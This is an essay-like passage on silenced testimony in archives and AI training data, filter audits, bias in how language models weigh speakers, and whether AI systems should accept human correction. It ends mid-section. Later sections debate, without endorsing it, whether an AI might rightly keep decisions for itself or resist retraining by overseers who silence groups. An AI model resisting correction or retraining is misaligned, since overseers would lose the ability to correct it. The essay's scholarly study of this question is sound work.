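The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether personal stories change minds when arguments do not. In the first experiment in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), canvassers in Tennessee and California knocked on doors between August and October 2018 to talk about immigrants living in the country illegally. They reached 2,374 people, whom the researchers had randomly divided into three groups.

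With one group, the canvassers exchanged stories and listened without judging, then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. With the second, they left out the stories but kept the rest. The third group talked briefly with them about something else. The participants also answered what looked like unrelated opinion surveys, the last about four and a half months later.

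The conversations with stories reduced hostility to these immigrants, and the effect was still present in the last survey. It was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. On average, people in this group strongly supported 33 per cent of the policies in the survey, compared with 29 per cent in the third group. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost at once, so the effect on those who stayed to talk was larger. Arguments without stories had no detectable effect.

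The version with stories lasted 11 minutes on average and the one without lasted 5, so some of the difference might have come from the extra time. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because in their second experiment a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one. They never tested stories without arguments, so their result shows that stories helped, but not that stories alone would have been enough.

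It is less clear that voters changed their minds because they had heard from immigrants. The canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, but they focused on asking voters to recall a time when someone had shown them compassion. Canvassers who were not immigrants also changed opinions. Some voters may have become more sympathetic mainly by remembering their own troubles.

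Other experiments tested something closer to testimony. In 2016, canvassers in four American cities showed some voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. Hostility to transgender people fell by 0.08 standard deviations, even when voters told no stories of their own. The effect persisted when the surveys included an opposing advertisement. In a third experiment, phone conversations had about half that effect.

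Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then tested the kinds of story separately in three more field studies. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group was enough to produce a lasting change. Asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own, or to talk about someone they knew from that group, had no detectable additional effect. This is good experimental evidence for the fourth step, although the people in such a story need not be present, since a canvasser can pass it on.

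A change of 0.08 standard deviations could matter in a close vote, but it is far smaller than the change of mind that would have made a planter free the people he owned. The canvassers' listeners also had little to lose by agreeing with them. And stories can change minds whether or not the new opinion is right. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that hearing their opponents' point of view can make activists less hostile to them. Listening may soften people towards whoever is talking, including an impostor like Binjamin Wilkomirski.

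## Since 2021: missing voices in the text that trains AI

A voter at her door can hear a story that nobody has written down, but a language model learns mainly from text. For a person's words to reach the model, somebody has to write them down, keep the paper and digitize it. The file then has to pass the developer's filters, and even if it does, other people's text may vastly outweigh it.

### How archives lose people

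The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that archival silences, the gaps where a group's own words should be, enter history when people create sources, when they gather the sources into archives, when they use the archives to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter.

Trouillot's main case was the revolution in Saint-Domingue. In 1790 a French colonist called La Barre wrote to his wife that the slaves were calm and a revolt was impossible. One began the following year. La Barre's letter survives, but there is almost no record of what the enslaved people around him were saying to each other. Few of them could write, and nobody who kept written records was asking them. Trouillot thought Europeans could not conceive of slaves planning a revolution, so they explained away the news of it, and many later historians played it down too.

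People sometimes fill part of such a gap later. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme that employed out-of-work writers, interviewed more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Most of them were over 80 and had been children under slavery, so they knew less about what it did to adults. Most of the interviewers were white southerners. Many of the people interviewed were poor and hoped the interviewer could get them a pension, which gave them a reason to be polite about their former owners.

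Historians believe that Susan Hamlin and Susan Hamilton, interviewed separately in Charleston, South Carolina, were the same woman. Jessie Butler, who was white, recorded Hamlin's memories of a kind master. Augustus Ladson, who was Black, recorded Hamilton's memories of savage whippings and of owners who broke up families by sale. If a developer adds both interviews to a training set, they will look like accounts from two witnesses who disagree.

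Officials also changed the record after the interviews. They told interviewers how to spell Black speech. In the 1970s, the historian George Rawick found many interviews that state offices had never sent to Washington and some that they had edited before sending. The collection is still the largest body of testimony from people who lived under American slavery.

### What libraries scanned

Historical language models are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Several teams have built them since 2025, and their detailed accounts of their sources show how much material can be lost when collections are digitized.

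In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. One institution, the Jagiellonian library in Kraków, had digitised 79 per cent of the text, so whatever it did not collect or scan is likely to be missing. Poland's national library has the best newspapers of the period, but its server rejected requests for their text while Kocur was building the collection. He also tried to correct twenty scanned passages by hand, but could not work out the original text of nine because the scanning software had jumbled columns or lost text.

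*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of the tokens. Records of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence, make up only 0.07 per cent. The training data includes no historical records from English-speaking regions outside the United States and Britain.

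Dating errors can remove most of a period's books from a collection. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted Chinese books written before 1840, but the files had no dates. His first method assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The resulting collection contained twentieth-century text but almost nothing from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. Liu then had another language model date the books and cleaned the collection. It now holds 12,262 books, though he still found some later material in it.

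### The C4 audit

Developers of modern language models get their training data mostly from web pages. Many use a pretraining filter, a program that removes some of this text before training. They have good reason to, since a model that learns from pornography and abuse is more likely to produce them.

Google researchers built the C4 dataset from web pages collected in April 2019, removing any page that contained a word from a list of about 400, mostly sexual terms and slurs. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues used software to guess the dialect of each page, and found that the list had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. It had also removed many pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive.

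Such software makes mistakes, but the dialect figures cover text that members of a group wrote, so they are directly relevant to testimony. The rule would also have removed many web copies of the 1930s interviews, because formerly enslaved people often repeated the slurs owners had used for them.

### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are safety filters that check what users type and what a model answers. In 102,727 English documents from a public collection of web pages, they found 72,659 sentences that at least one pretraining filter flagged. They then measured how often each of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups.

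The table gives some of their results, as percentages of those already flagged sentences. "Cisgender" refers to people who are not transgender.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender | Transgender | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining filters* | | | | | | |
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words) | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
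| DOLMA (toxicity classifier) | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| *Guardrails* | | | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures only partly support this. Hatebase, DOLMA and HateBERT flagged women and men at almost the same rate, and none of them flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people. The large differences come from the three guardrails and the Shutterstock list, which C4 used.

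The percentages also leave out sentences that passed all four filters. The Shutterstock list flagged 77 per cent of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flagged, not 77 per cent of all the sentences about them in the sample. The table therefore cannot show what share of a group's mentions a developer would lose.

The Central American figures are the most extreme. The audit gives no count for the region, but the published percentages are only possible if at least about 450 of the 9,975 sentences from all regions came from Central America. That is too many for a few unusual sentences to explain the result. However, all of them could come from a small number of web pages, and the audit's margins of error for these rates treat every sentence as independent. Nearly all of these sentences contained a word on the Shutterstock list, since the list can only flag sentences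 that do. Perhaps many came from pornographic sites that label women by nationality. If so, the figure is weak evidence of what a filter would do to a Guatemalan's account of the civil war.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages do not apply to flagged text in general. The students agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

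The audit measured mentions of groups, not testimony by their members. A sentence about a transgender woman may come from her, from a reporter or from someone insulting her. The students gave first-person testimony as a reason for keeping a sentence only 16 times.

A filter based on a word list may be especially likely to remove testimony about sexual abuse. The phrase in the Salthill school's file, "a grave indiscretion with one of the boys", contains no word that such a list would catch, but a former pupil who described the same act plainly might use several. The filter could therefore keep the institution's account and remove the victim's, though the audit did not test for this.

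Text that passes every filter may still be a tiny part of the training data. The 1930s interviews fill about 10,000 typed pages, or perhaps five million tokens. In a training set of three trillion tokens, that is fewer than two in every million. Researchers can't tell from such counts how much weight a trained model gives to different speakers, so they have to test the model itself.

### What historical models say about empire and minorities

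If leaving people out of the record helped create moral blind spots, a model trained on that record might reproduce them. The evidence is limited but suggestive.

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on mainly British text from 1800 to 1875. The text contains five male pronouns for every female one. India appears more than 110,000 times, but the researchers found that the text mostly presents distant territories as places for British people to govern, trade with, convert or fight over. They then mapped fifty words by how similarly the model represents them. "Progress" was close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it was close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

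This map is better evidence of which words Victorian authors used in similar ways than of the model's opinion of empire. When Luo and colleagues asked a TimeCapsule model of the same size about 394 events from before its cutoff, it got none fully right. Given the word "computer", TimeCapsule described a diseased lung.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend leaving the prejudice in, which they call "archival honesty". They argue that a model trained to avoid racist and imperialist language would be useless for studying racism and empire. That seems right, but leaving the prejudice in preserves only one side of the exchange. The model was trained on plenty of what officials and missionaries wrote about Indians, and presumably on very little of what Indians said about them.

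Kocur gave two of his Polish models the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one continued with a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a population study with invented statistics, giving a figure of 82,000 Jews in the province and, three lines later, 700,000 foreign Jews. Because the phrase was likely to prompt such text, Kocur also tried openings that named no group. The larger model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12 per cent of 2,577 continuations. He read 32 of those by hand and judged three of them prejudiced, but the sample was too small for a reliable rate. Five modern language models rated a similar set, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was more than six times the lowest.

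The largest of the documented models is Talkie-1930 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) let 121 people in Britain and the United States talk to it. Many asked whether women were equal to men, or whether all races were equal. They often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but contradicted it for particular groups. Anderson found the same combination in American slaveholders, who accepted that all people were equal before God and kept slaves anyway. The resemblance is only suggestive, since a weak model contradicts itself on many subjects.

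Slavery would be the most relevant test, but no published study seems to have systematically questioned these models about it. A model with a cutoff of 1913 or 1930 could have learned from Douglass, Prince and Jacobs, whose books were already in print. It should contain nothing from the Federal Writers' Project interviews, which began later.

### Why this is not what people thought

Yakura and colleagues found that talking to Talkie lowered people's opinion of the past. Before the conversation, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued kindness and honesty at an average of 5.49 out of 7. Afterwards, the average was 4.66. In a comparison group that talked to a modern model, the average fell only slightly, from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers measured the change within minutes and do not know whether it lasted.

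So participants lowered their opinion of people in general after talking to a model trained on what some people had published. Yakura and colleagues warn against reading its answers as the beliefs of people in 1930, because people had such unequal ability to write, publish and preserve text. The views of a farm worker who thought her Black neighbours were her equals, for example, are probably missing from the data.

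For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, in the newsletter Res Obscura, a historian asked 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and home. The answers give an idea of whose voices the model does reflect. The speakers it made up were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, and they included physicians, journalists and gentlemen. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. Talkie therefore mixes several generations, and an answer about race might come from before the American Civil War or from the 1920s.

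Later ideas also get into models trained on old text. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains that the main reason for training such models is that modern ones cannot set aside what they have learned about later events. Yet Talkie could name the American president of 1936, and one of the 1913 models had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the second leak to a long-running publication that the library had dated by its first year. They add that modern social values may also have leaked in and would be harder to detect than a name or a date.

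Modern AI models also helped train Talkie's chat version. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, quotes Talkie's makers, who explain that one version of Anthropic's Claude judged the chat version's answers during training and another held practice conversations with it. A surprisingly tolerant answer from Talkie about women or race may therefore come from Claude.

Even a perfectly sealed collection would contain conflicting views. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write from a particular position in the past. It deliberately includes women writers, a former slave's account of his own life, and works printed in English in cities such as Bombay and Peking. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British government commission reported in 1882 that his advocacy had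 been decisive. The Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu answered in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on Indian education. Both answers are authentic, so anyone who asks a model only what people thought at the time may get the commission's view and never learn that Basu disagreed. None of the models tested was fully convincing.

Comparing two models would be more informative than questioning one. Liu trained small Chinese models in the same way on collections with different coverage. Adding later court records helped the model predict accounts of events after 1840 better, and the difference began in the 1820s, the decade where the added records start. Liu was studying the effect of dates, but the same method could measure the effect of testimony. A team could train one model on everything published in English before 1913 and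 another on the same text without the slave narratives, then ask both about slavery. The narratives are such a small share of the text that the answers might hardly differ. The team would then have to add copies of the narratives to find out how much testimony it takes to change the answers.

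## 2025–2026: whose testimony an AI's moral reflection might discount

A model that has read someone's testimony may still give it too little weight. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by changing a speaker's dialect, name, medical history or rank, keeping the rest of the text the same, and checking whether the model's answers change.

### Dialect

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models describe people who write in African American English and in standard American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts that the models attached adjectives to African American English that were worse than those in any human stereotype of Black Americans recorded since the 1930s. When a prompt named the race, the models were comparatively complimentary. Training on human feedback widened this gap because it changed what the models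 wrote about race but not how they reacted to dialect.

Newer models react in much the same way. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in African American English and one in standard English, and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often than the standard one. They called its speaker educated 69 points less often, hireable about 30 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often. The gap in professionalism may partly reflect a real convention, since many American employers treat standard English as the professional register, but a dialect's grammar is not evidence of the speaker's intelligence.

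Changing only a person's name had much smaller effects, and some favoured minorities. The models called people with typically Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often than people with typically white names, but hireable 3 points more often. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found prejudice against dialect speakers in every model they tested. Telling the model outright that someone spoke a dialect made the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect for African American English, so developers may have taught models to be careful with the names of races but not dialects. The 2026 paper also reports a larger bias when a model compares two texts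 than when it rates each alone. That would matter if someone asked a model to settle a dispute between a tenant and a landlord.

The bias does not always favour the same groups. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, trained 38 small, older models to judge whether Bengali text is positive or negative. Sixty-one per cent of the models scored male identities higher, and 24 per cent scored female identities higher. The backgrounds of the people who built the datasets did not significantly predict which identities a model scored higher.

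A reader can believe a speaker who seems uneducated, but may be less likely to believe one who seems angry. All 19 of Törnberg's models were also more likely to find anger in African American English, and the police who mistook Duwayne Brooks's distress for aggression seem not to have believed him.

### What the doctor wrote

Medical cases come closer to testing belief, because a doctor often has little except the patient's word to go on. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote notes on imaginary patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then reworded up to 21 passages in each note to express doubt, blame or contempt, leaving vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, they changed a statement that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" to describe him as "insisting" on it. Nine leading models chose among four treatment plans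 for each patient.

All nine models tended to recommend less care after reading the reworded notes. Rewording one sentence was enough to change their decisions, and expressions of doubt reduced recommended treatment the most. The patient's race, sex, age and name mattered far less. Recommended care fell most for fibromyalgia patients, perhaps because no test can confirm their pain. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, which suggests they were poor at spotting the wording that influenced them.

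The word "insisting" adds no fact about the pain, and a single use of a word like this should not change the patient's treatment. A careful reader might still give some weight to a note that expresses doubt, because a doctor who has met the patient may have a good reason for it. More treatment is also not always better.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and they could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. Their results on opioids were less precise. Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged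 from 6 to 93 per cent across models.

Their pilot may be more informative about testimony than the main study. In the pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 60 to 100 per cent of their answers. So the models often accepted a patient's rating when they had one. Young and Matthews then replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room. As a result, the main study did not test whether the models believed patients.

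Young and Matthews also cite a 2026 test of emergency triage by Philip Jarrett and colleagues. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not.

If these results hold in real hospitals, a model may ignore a patient's race and still adopt the last doctor's opinion of her. Albert Priddy's file on Carrie Buck alleged "untruthfulness", and a model with no bias of its own could discount her testimony because of that file.

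### Rank and role

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests credibility more directly, by repeating with AI models an experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated impressive-sounding nonsense that researchers attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the guru higher, in one case by 4.6 points on a seven-point scale. The guru lost credibility when he used the vocabulary of physics, while the scientist's credibility changed little with the subject. Because the statements are meaningless, nobody can say which rating was right. But a model that matches speakers to subjects in this way might accept an Indigenous elder's testimony about her religion and discount her testimony about the river, much as the court did with the Sarayaku.

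Credentials can also make models more likely to accept wrong answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested a model that saw other AI systems' answers before giving its own. The model went along with a wrong majority 13.3 per cent of the time. That rose to 19.6 per cent when the majority was labelled "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2 per cent when it was labelled as lacking that credential.

Almost none of this research measures a credibility deficit in the strict sense. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) proposes ways to measure one, but applies them only to a simulation. To find a deficit in a real model, researchers could give it true and false statements from each group and check how well it tells true from false, as *The Marley Hypothesis* did with students.

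### Those who left little or no testimony

Many people's words never reach a model. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) reports that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text online. Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a great deal for its size. The paper classes 27 per cent of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants". That name exaggerates the size of most of them, because the group includes any language above the median in strength offline and below it online, and most of these must be far smaller than Javanese. Their living speakers could still testify if asked in a language they knew.

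Prisoners can often write, but their jailers may control what leaves the prison. People harmed as small children may not testify until decades later, as happened at Australia's royal commission, and babies who die never can.

Animals give evidence by what they do, such as limping, struggling or avoiding a place, but they cannot object when a farmer misreads it. Everything in a model's training data about farm animals comes from people, many of whom eat them. Future people cannot give any evidence. Ruining the world they will live in could still be a moral blind spot, although Fricker's theory does not cover their case because nobody has silenced them out of prejudice. A model can only predict what they would say, and its predictions may well sound like the people who wrote its training data.

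### What AI systems report about themselves

AI systems write plenty about their own states, and most people dismiss it. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that they do so inconsistently. When a chatbot gives the date of a battle, its users treat it more like a witness than a thermometer. They argue with it, expect reasons and accept its corrections. When it writes that it finds a problem interesting, they reply that it is only repeating its training data, even though it learned about the battle from training data too.

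Petruzella, who used Claude Opus 4.5 in writing the article, objects to reasoning about AI systems that could not detect feelings if they existed. He does not claim that the systems feel anything. Many people accept a model's denial of feelings and explain away its claim to have them, although training shapes both. They treat behaviour as relevant until it points towards feelings, and then object that the system is made of silicon. Petruzella compares this to testimonial injustice but leaves open whether anyone can wrong an AI system. He proposes that researchers give claims and denials equal initial weight, compare them with the system's behaviour and internal workings, and state in advance what would change their minds.

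The best reply is that the two kinds of statement have different origins. Historians examined evidence about the battle and wrote books, and the model learned from the books. Training text about human feelings can teach a model the words for feelings without giving it any access to its own. Petruzella answers that nobody can check a human report of pain from outside either. Critics can respond that people believe each other because they have similar bodies and brains. He replies that people already believe some animals are conscious and doubt that others are, so they must be relying on particular features, and should say which ones a machine would need. He adds that a denial of inner life proves little, because patients with depersonalisation disorder sincerely report having none while plainly having experiences.

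If a model trained on human writing would claim to have feelings whether or not it had any, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. A hearer who discounts it for that reason is relying on evidence about how the system came to produce the words, not on prejudice. A trained denial is uninformative for the same reason, so Petruzella is right to ask that claims and denials be treated equally, but equal treatment doesn't make either informative. Researchers would first need evidence that a model's reports vary with something inside it.

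### Naming today's taboos

In "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argued that people today are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. Nearly every earlier society did, and there are so many ways to be wrong about who matters morally and what they are owed that no society is likely to have avoided them all. He recommended more research into moral questions, and institutions that can change quickly once people discover a mistake.

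In a small, informal test, an experimenter checked whether language models could help with that research. The experimenter gave them the example of Casimir Liszinski, whom Poland executed for atheism in 1689, and asked for present-day taboos that might deserve questioning in the same way, excluding views that any large group openly defends. After running the prompt ten times on each of three Claude models and two OpenAI models, the experimenter found that most did fairly well, though GPT-4o did badly.

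The test had limits. One person scored the answers, partly by whether they would be uncomfortable posting the statement online. The models may have reproduced taboos from published lists. Naming a taboo also does not show that a model can tell a bad taboo from a good one. A model that mimics its user's values may question taboos only when someone asks it to.

A taboo is a view that people know about but do not want to hear, so it has usually left some trace in writing. A further limit, more important for testimony, is that a wrong whose victims nobody wrote about may leave no taboo to find, and better prompts would not help much.

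### The argument for accepting correction

If victims' silence helped cause past errors, an AI system has a reason to be modest about its own moral conclusions. The argument goes like this:

1. Sincere people have upheld grave wrongs partly because they did not hear the people they wronged.
2. An AI system reflects on a record with similar gaps.
3. Reflection cannot easily detect missing evidence.
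4. So an AI system that wants to act well should accept correction from outside.

The first premise is true in only some cases. Many English readers in 1831 had false beliefs about slavery that Mary Prince could correct, but the officials who wrote Japan's sterilisation notice knew that people objected. The second premise is well supported, given what archives and filters leave out.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some practice gravely wrongs a group. If the group's members can write freely, the chance of finding no complaint in the record might be 5 per cent if the practice wrongs them and 90 per cent if it does not. Finding no complaint should then lower the reader's estimate to about 1 per cent. But if nothing the members say can reach the record, it will contain no complaint whether or not the practice wrongs them, so the estimate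 should stay at 20 per cent. A reader who does not know about the exclusion will do the first calculation and become unjustifiably confident that the practice does not gravely wrong the group.

A careful method does not remove the problem. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends that developers borrow a standard method from moral philosophy. A reasoner starts with judgements about particular cases and drops those made in haste or from self-interest. She then adjusts the rest, along with her general principles, until they agree with each other and with well-supported theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Critics have long objected that this may only make existing prejudices consistent with each other. Brophy answers that the outside theories can expose those prejudices. Sometimes they can, but an AI system learns the theories from the same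 record as everything else it learns. A reasoner who followed this method in 1924 might well have counted eugenics among the well-supported theories.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises. They give an AI system a reason to listen to the people it affects, but the system could listen to everyone and still keep the final decision for itself. For example, Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed set of values will fail as the world changes, so values must stay open to revision. But Spizzirri wants systems to develop their values through continuing interaction, which is different from letting an overseer retrain them.

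The argument from listening to corrigibility also needs the premise that the system may misjudge what it hears without noticing. The tests of dialect and medical notes support this. Törnberg points out that models rarely mention such biases when they explain their decisions, and the models Huang and colleagues tested were poor at cleaning up the notes that swayed them. A system like that could interview every victim and still give their words too little weight. Someone outside it can, as these researchers did, compare its answers for two speakers who said the same thing, and can then retrain it if the answers differ.

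### When the overseers do the silencing

Overseers may themselves keep people from being heard. Leopold chose the commission that investigated his own colony, and Alberta's Eugenics Board met in private. Companies that sell AI models also oversee them. A company could retrain a system for beginning to take some group's complaints seriously, and the system would lose a true belief if it accepted the correction.

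Developers' published principles address part of this. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values without its knowing. Claude may still disagree, object openly and refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong. If Anthropic itself engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help, but even then it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in themselves.

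Under rules like Anthropic's, a system could refuse to help silence anyone, but it could not stop its overseers from replacing it with one that would help. This is a real drawback. The case for accepting it is that a system that resists whenever it feels sure is only as safe as its judgement, and many people who were wrong about slavery felt sure. Anderson's warning about unaccountable power would apply to such a system too. Courts, journalists and voters can correct a company, though they can be very slow, as people sterilised in Japan found. The objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it limits the argument to overseers who have heard from the people a system affects, because others have little basis for correcting it.

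### Reading more, and going to ask

An AI system has also read more testimony than any person could. A large modern model has probably read Douglass, Prince and Jacobs, and perhaps some of the interviews from the 1930s. Many of the people who oversee it have not, so it may be better informed about slavery than they are. It can also learn from written records, such as Virginia's laws, that a group was not allowed to testify, and then stop treating that group's silence as consent.

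Readers who know that some witnesses are missing still do not know what those witnesses would have said, and they may give too little weight to the testimony they do read. White abolitionists who had probably read slave narratives still thought freed people were lazy. People who oversee an AI system can help if they make different mistakes from the system's, for instance because they have met people who never wrote anything down. If they have learned mainly from the same books and websites as the system, their agreement with it adds little independent evidence.

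The most promising objection is that an AI system need not stop at what it has read. Current systems can search archives, write to people and talk with them in many languages. A system that did this well would have fewer gaps in what it knows, which would weaken this reason for accepting correction but not remove it. The dead cannot answer, and frightened people may tell an AI company's software even less than they told Guatemala's truth commission. A system also has to suspect a wrong before it knows whom to ask, and John Newton suspected none during his years as a slave-ship captain.

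## Ways for AI systems to hear the people they affect, as of December 2026

When a caseworker asks an AI system whether to pay a disability claim, the system's user is the caseworker, not the claimant. AI companies have mostly asked users or the general public for their opinions. Some of those people may have suffered because of an AI system, but the companies did not choose them for that reason.

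### Public input into a model's principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, and an AI system uses it to grade a model's answers during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that let the public write the list. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

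Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement. If 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.45 and failed, because the cut-off was about 0.72. This scoring partly answers the complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the method is a kind of majority rule, since the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But it protects only blocs big enough for the software to find. If 20 wheelchair users in a group of 700 all rejected a statement, that group's agreement would fall by less than 3 percentage points.

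Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics.

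The experiment left out anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. The researchers noted that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, and assumed that the filter would not skew the sample much. But that leaves 42 per cent who had not, and an AI system can help refuse a person's claim even if she has never heard of it. The researchers also narrowed who was protected when they changed one participant's statement, "Never sexually harass", to a rule that the AI should never sexually harass *users*.

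The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that big AI companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them. Anthropic's current *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic has also been talking to philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, and hopes these conversations might influence the document. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution puts Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that deploy Claude, then those of users. If an agency gives Claude a claimant's file, the claimant has no place in that order, although the order ranks only whose instructions count and doesn't cover whose interests do.

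For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time and differed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposed changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected others. It did not ask the participants whether its proposals expressed what they had meant. It also concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, so a complaint from a small group had little chance of changing the Spec.

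*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep such complaints on record in countries that build their own models, with Denmark as the example. A model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The minority's wording then stays in the document with the same standing as the majority's, so that anyone can see if one group keeps losing. This would help people who object to a rule, but not a claimant who says that the system misread her medical notes, because that is a question of fact that somebody has to investigate.

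### Recording who is speaking

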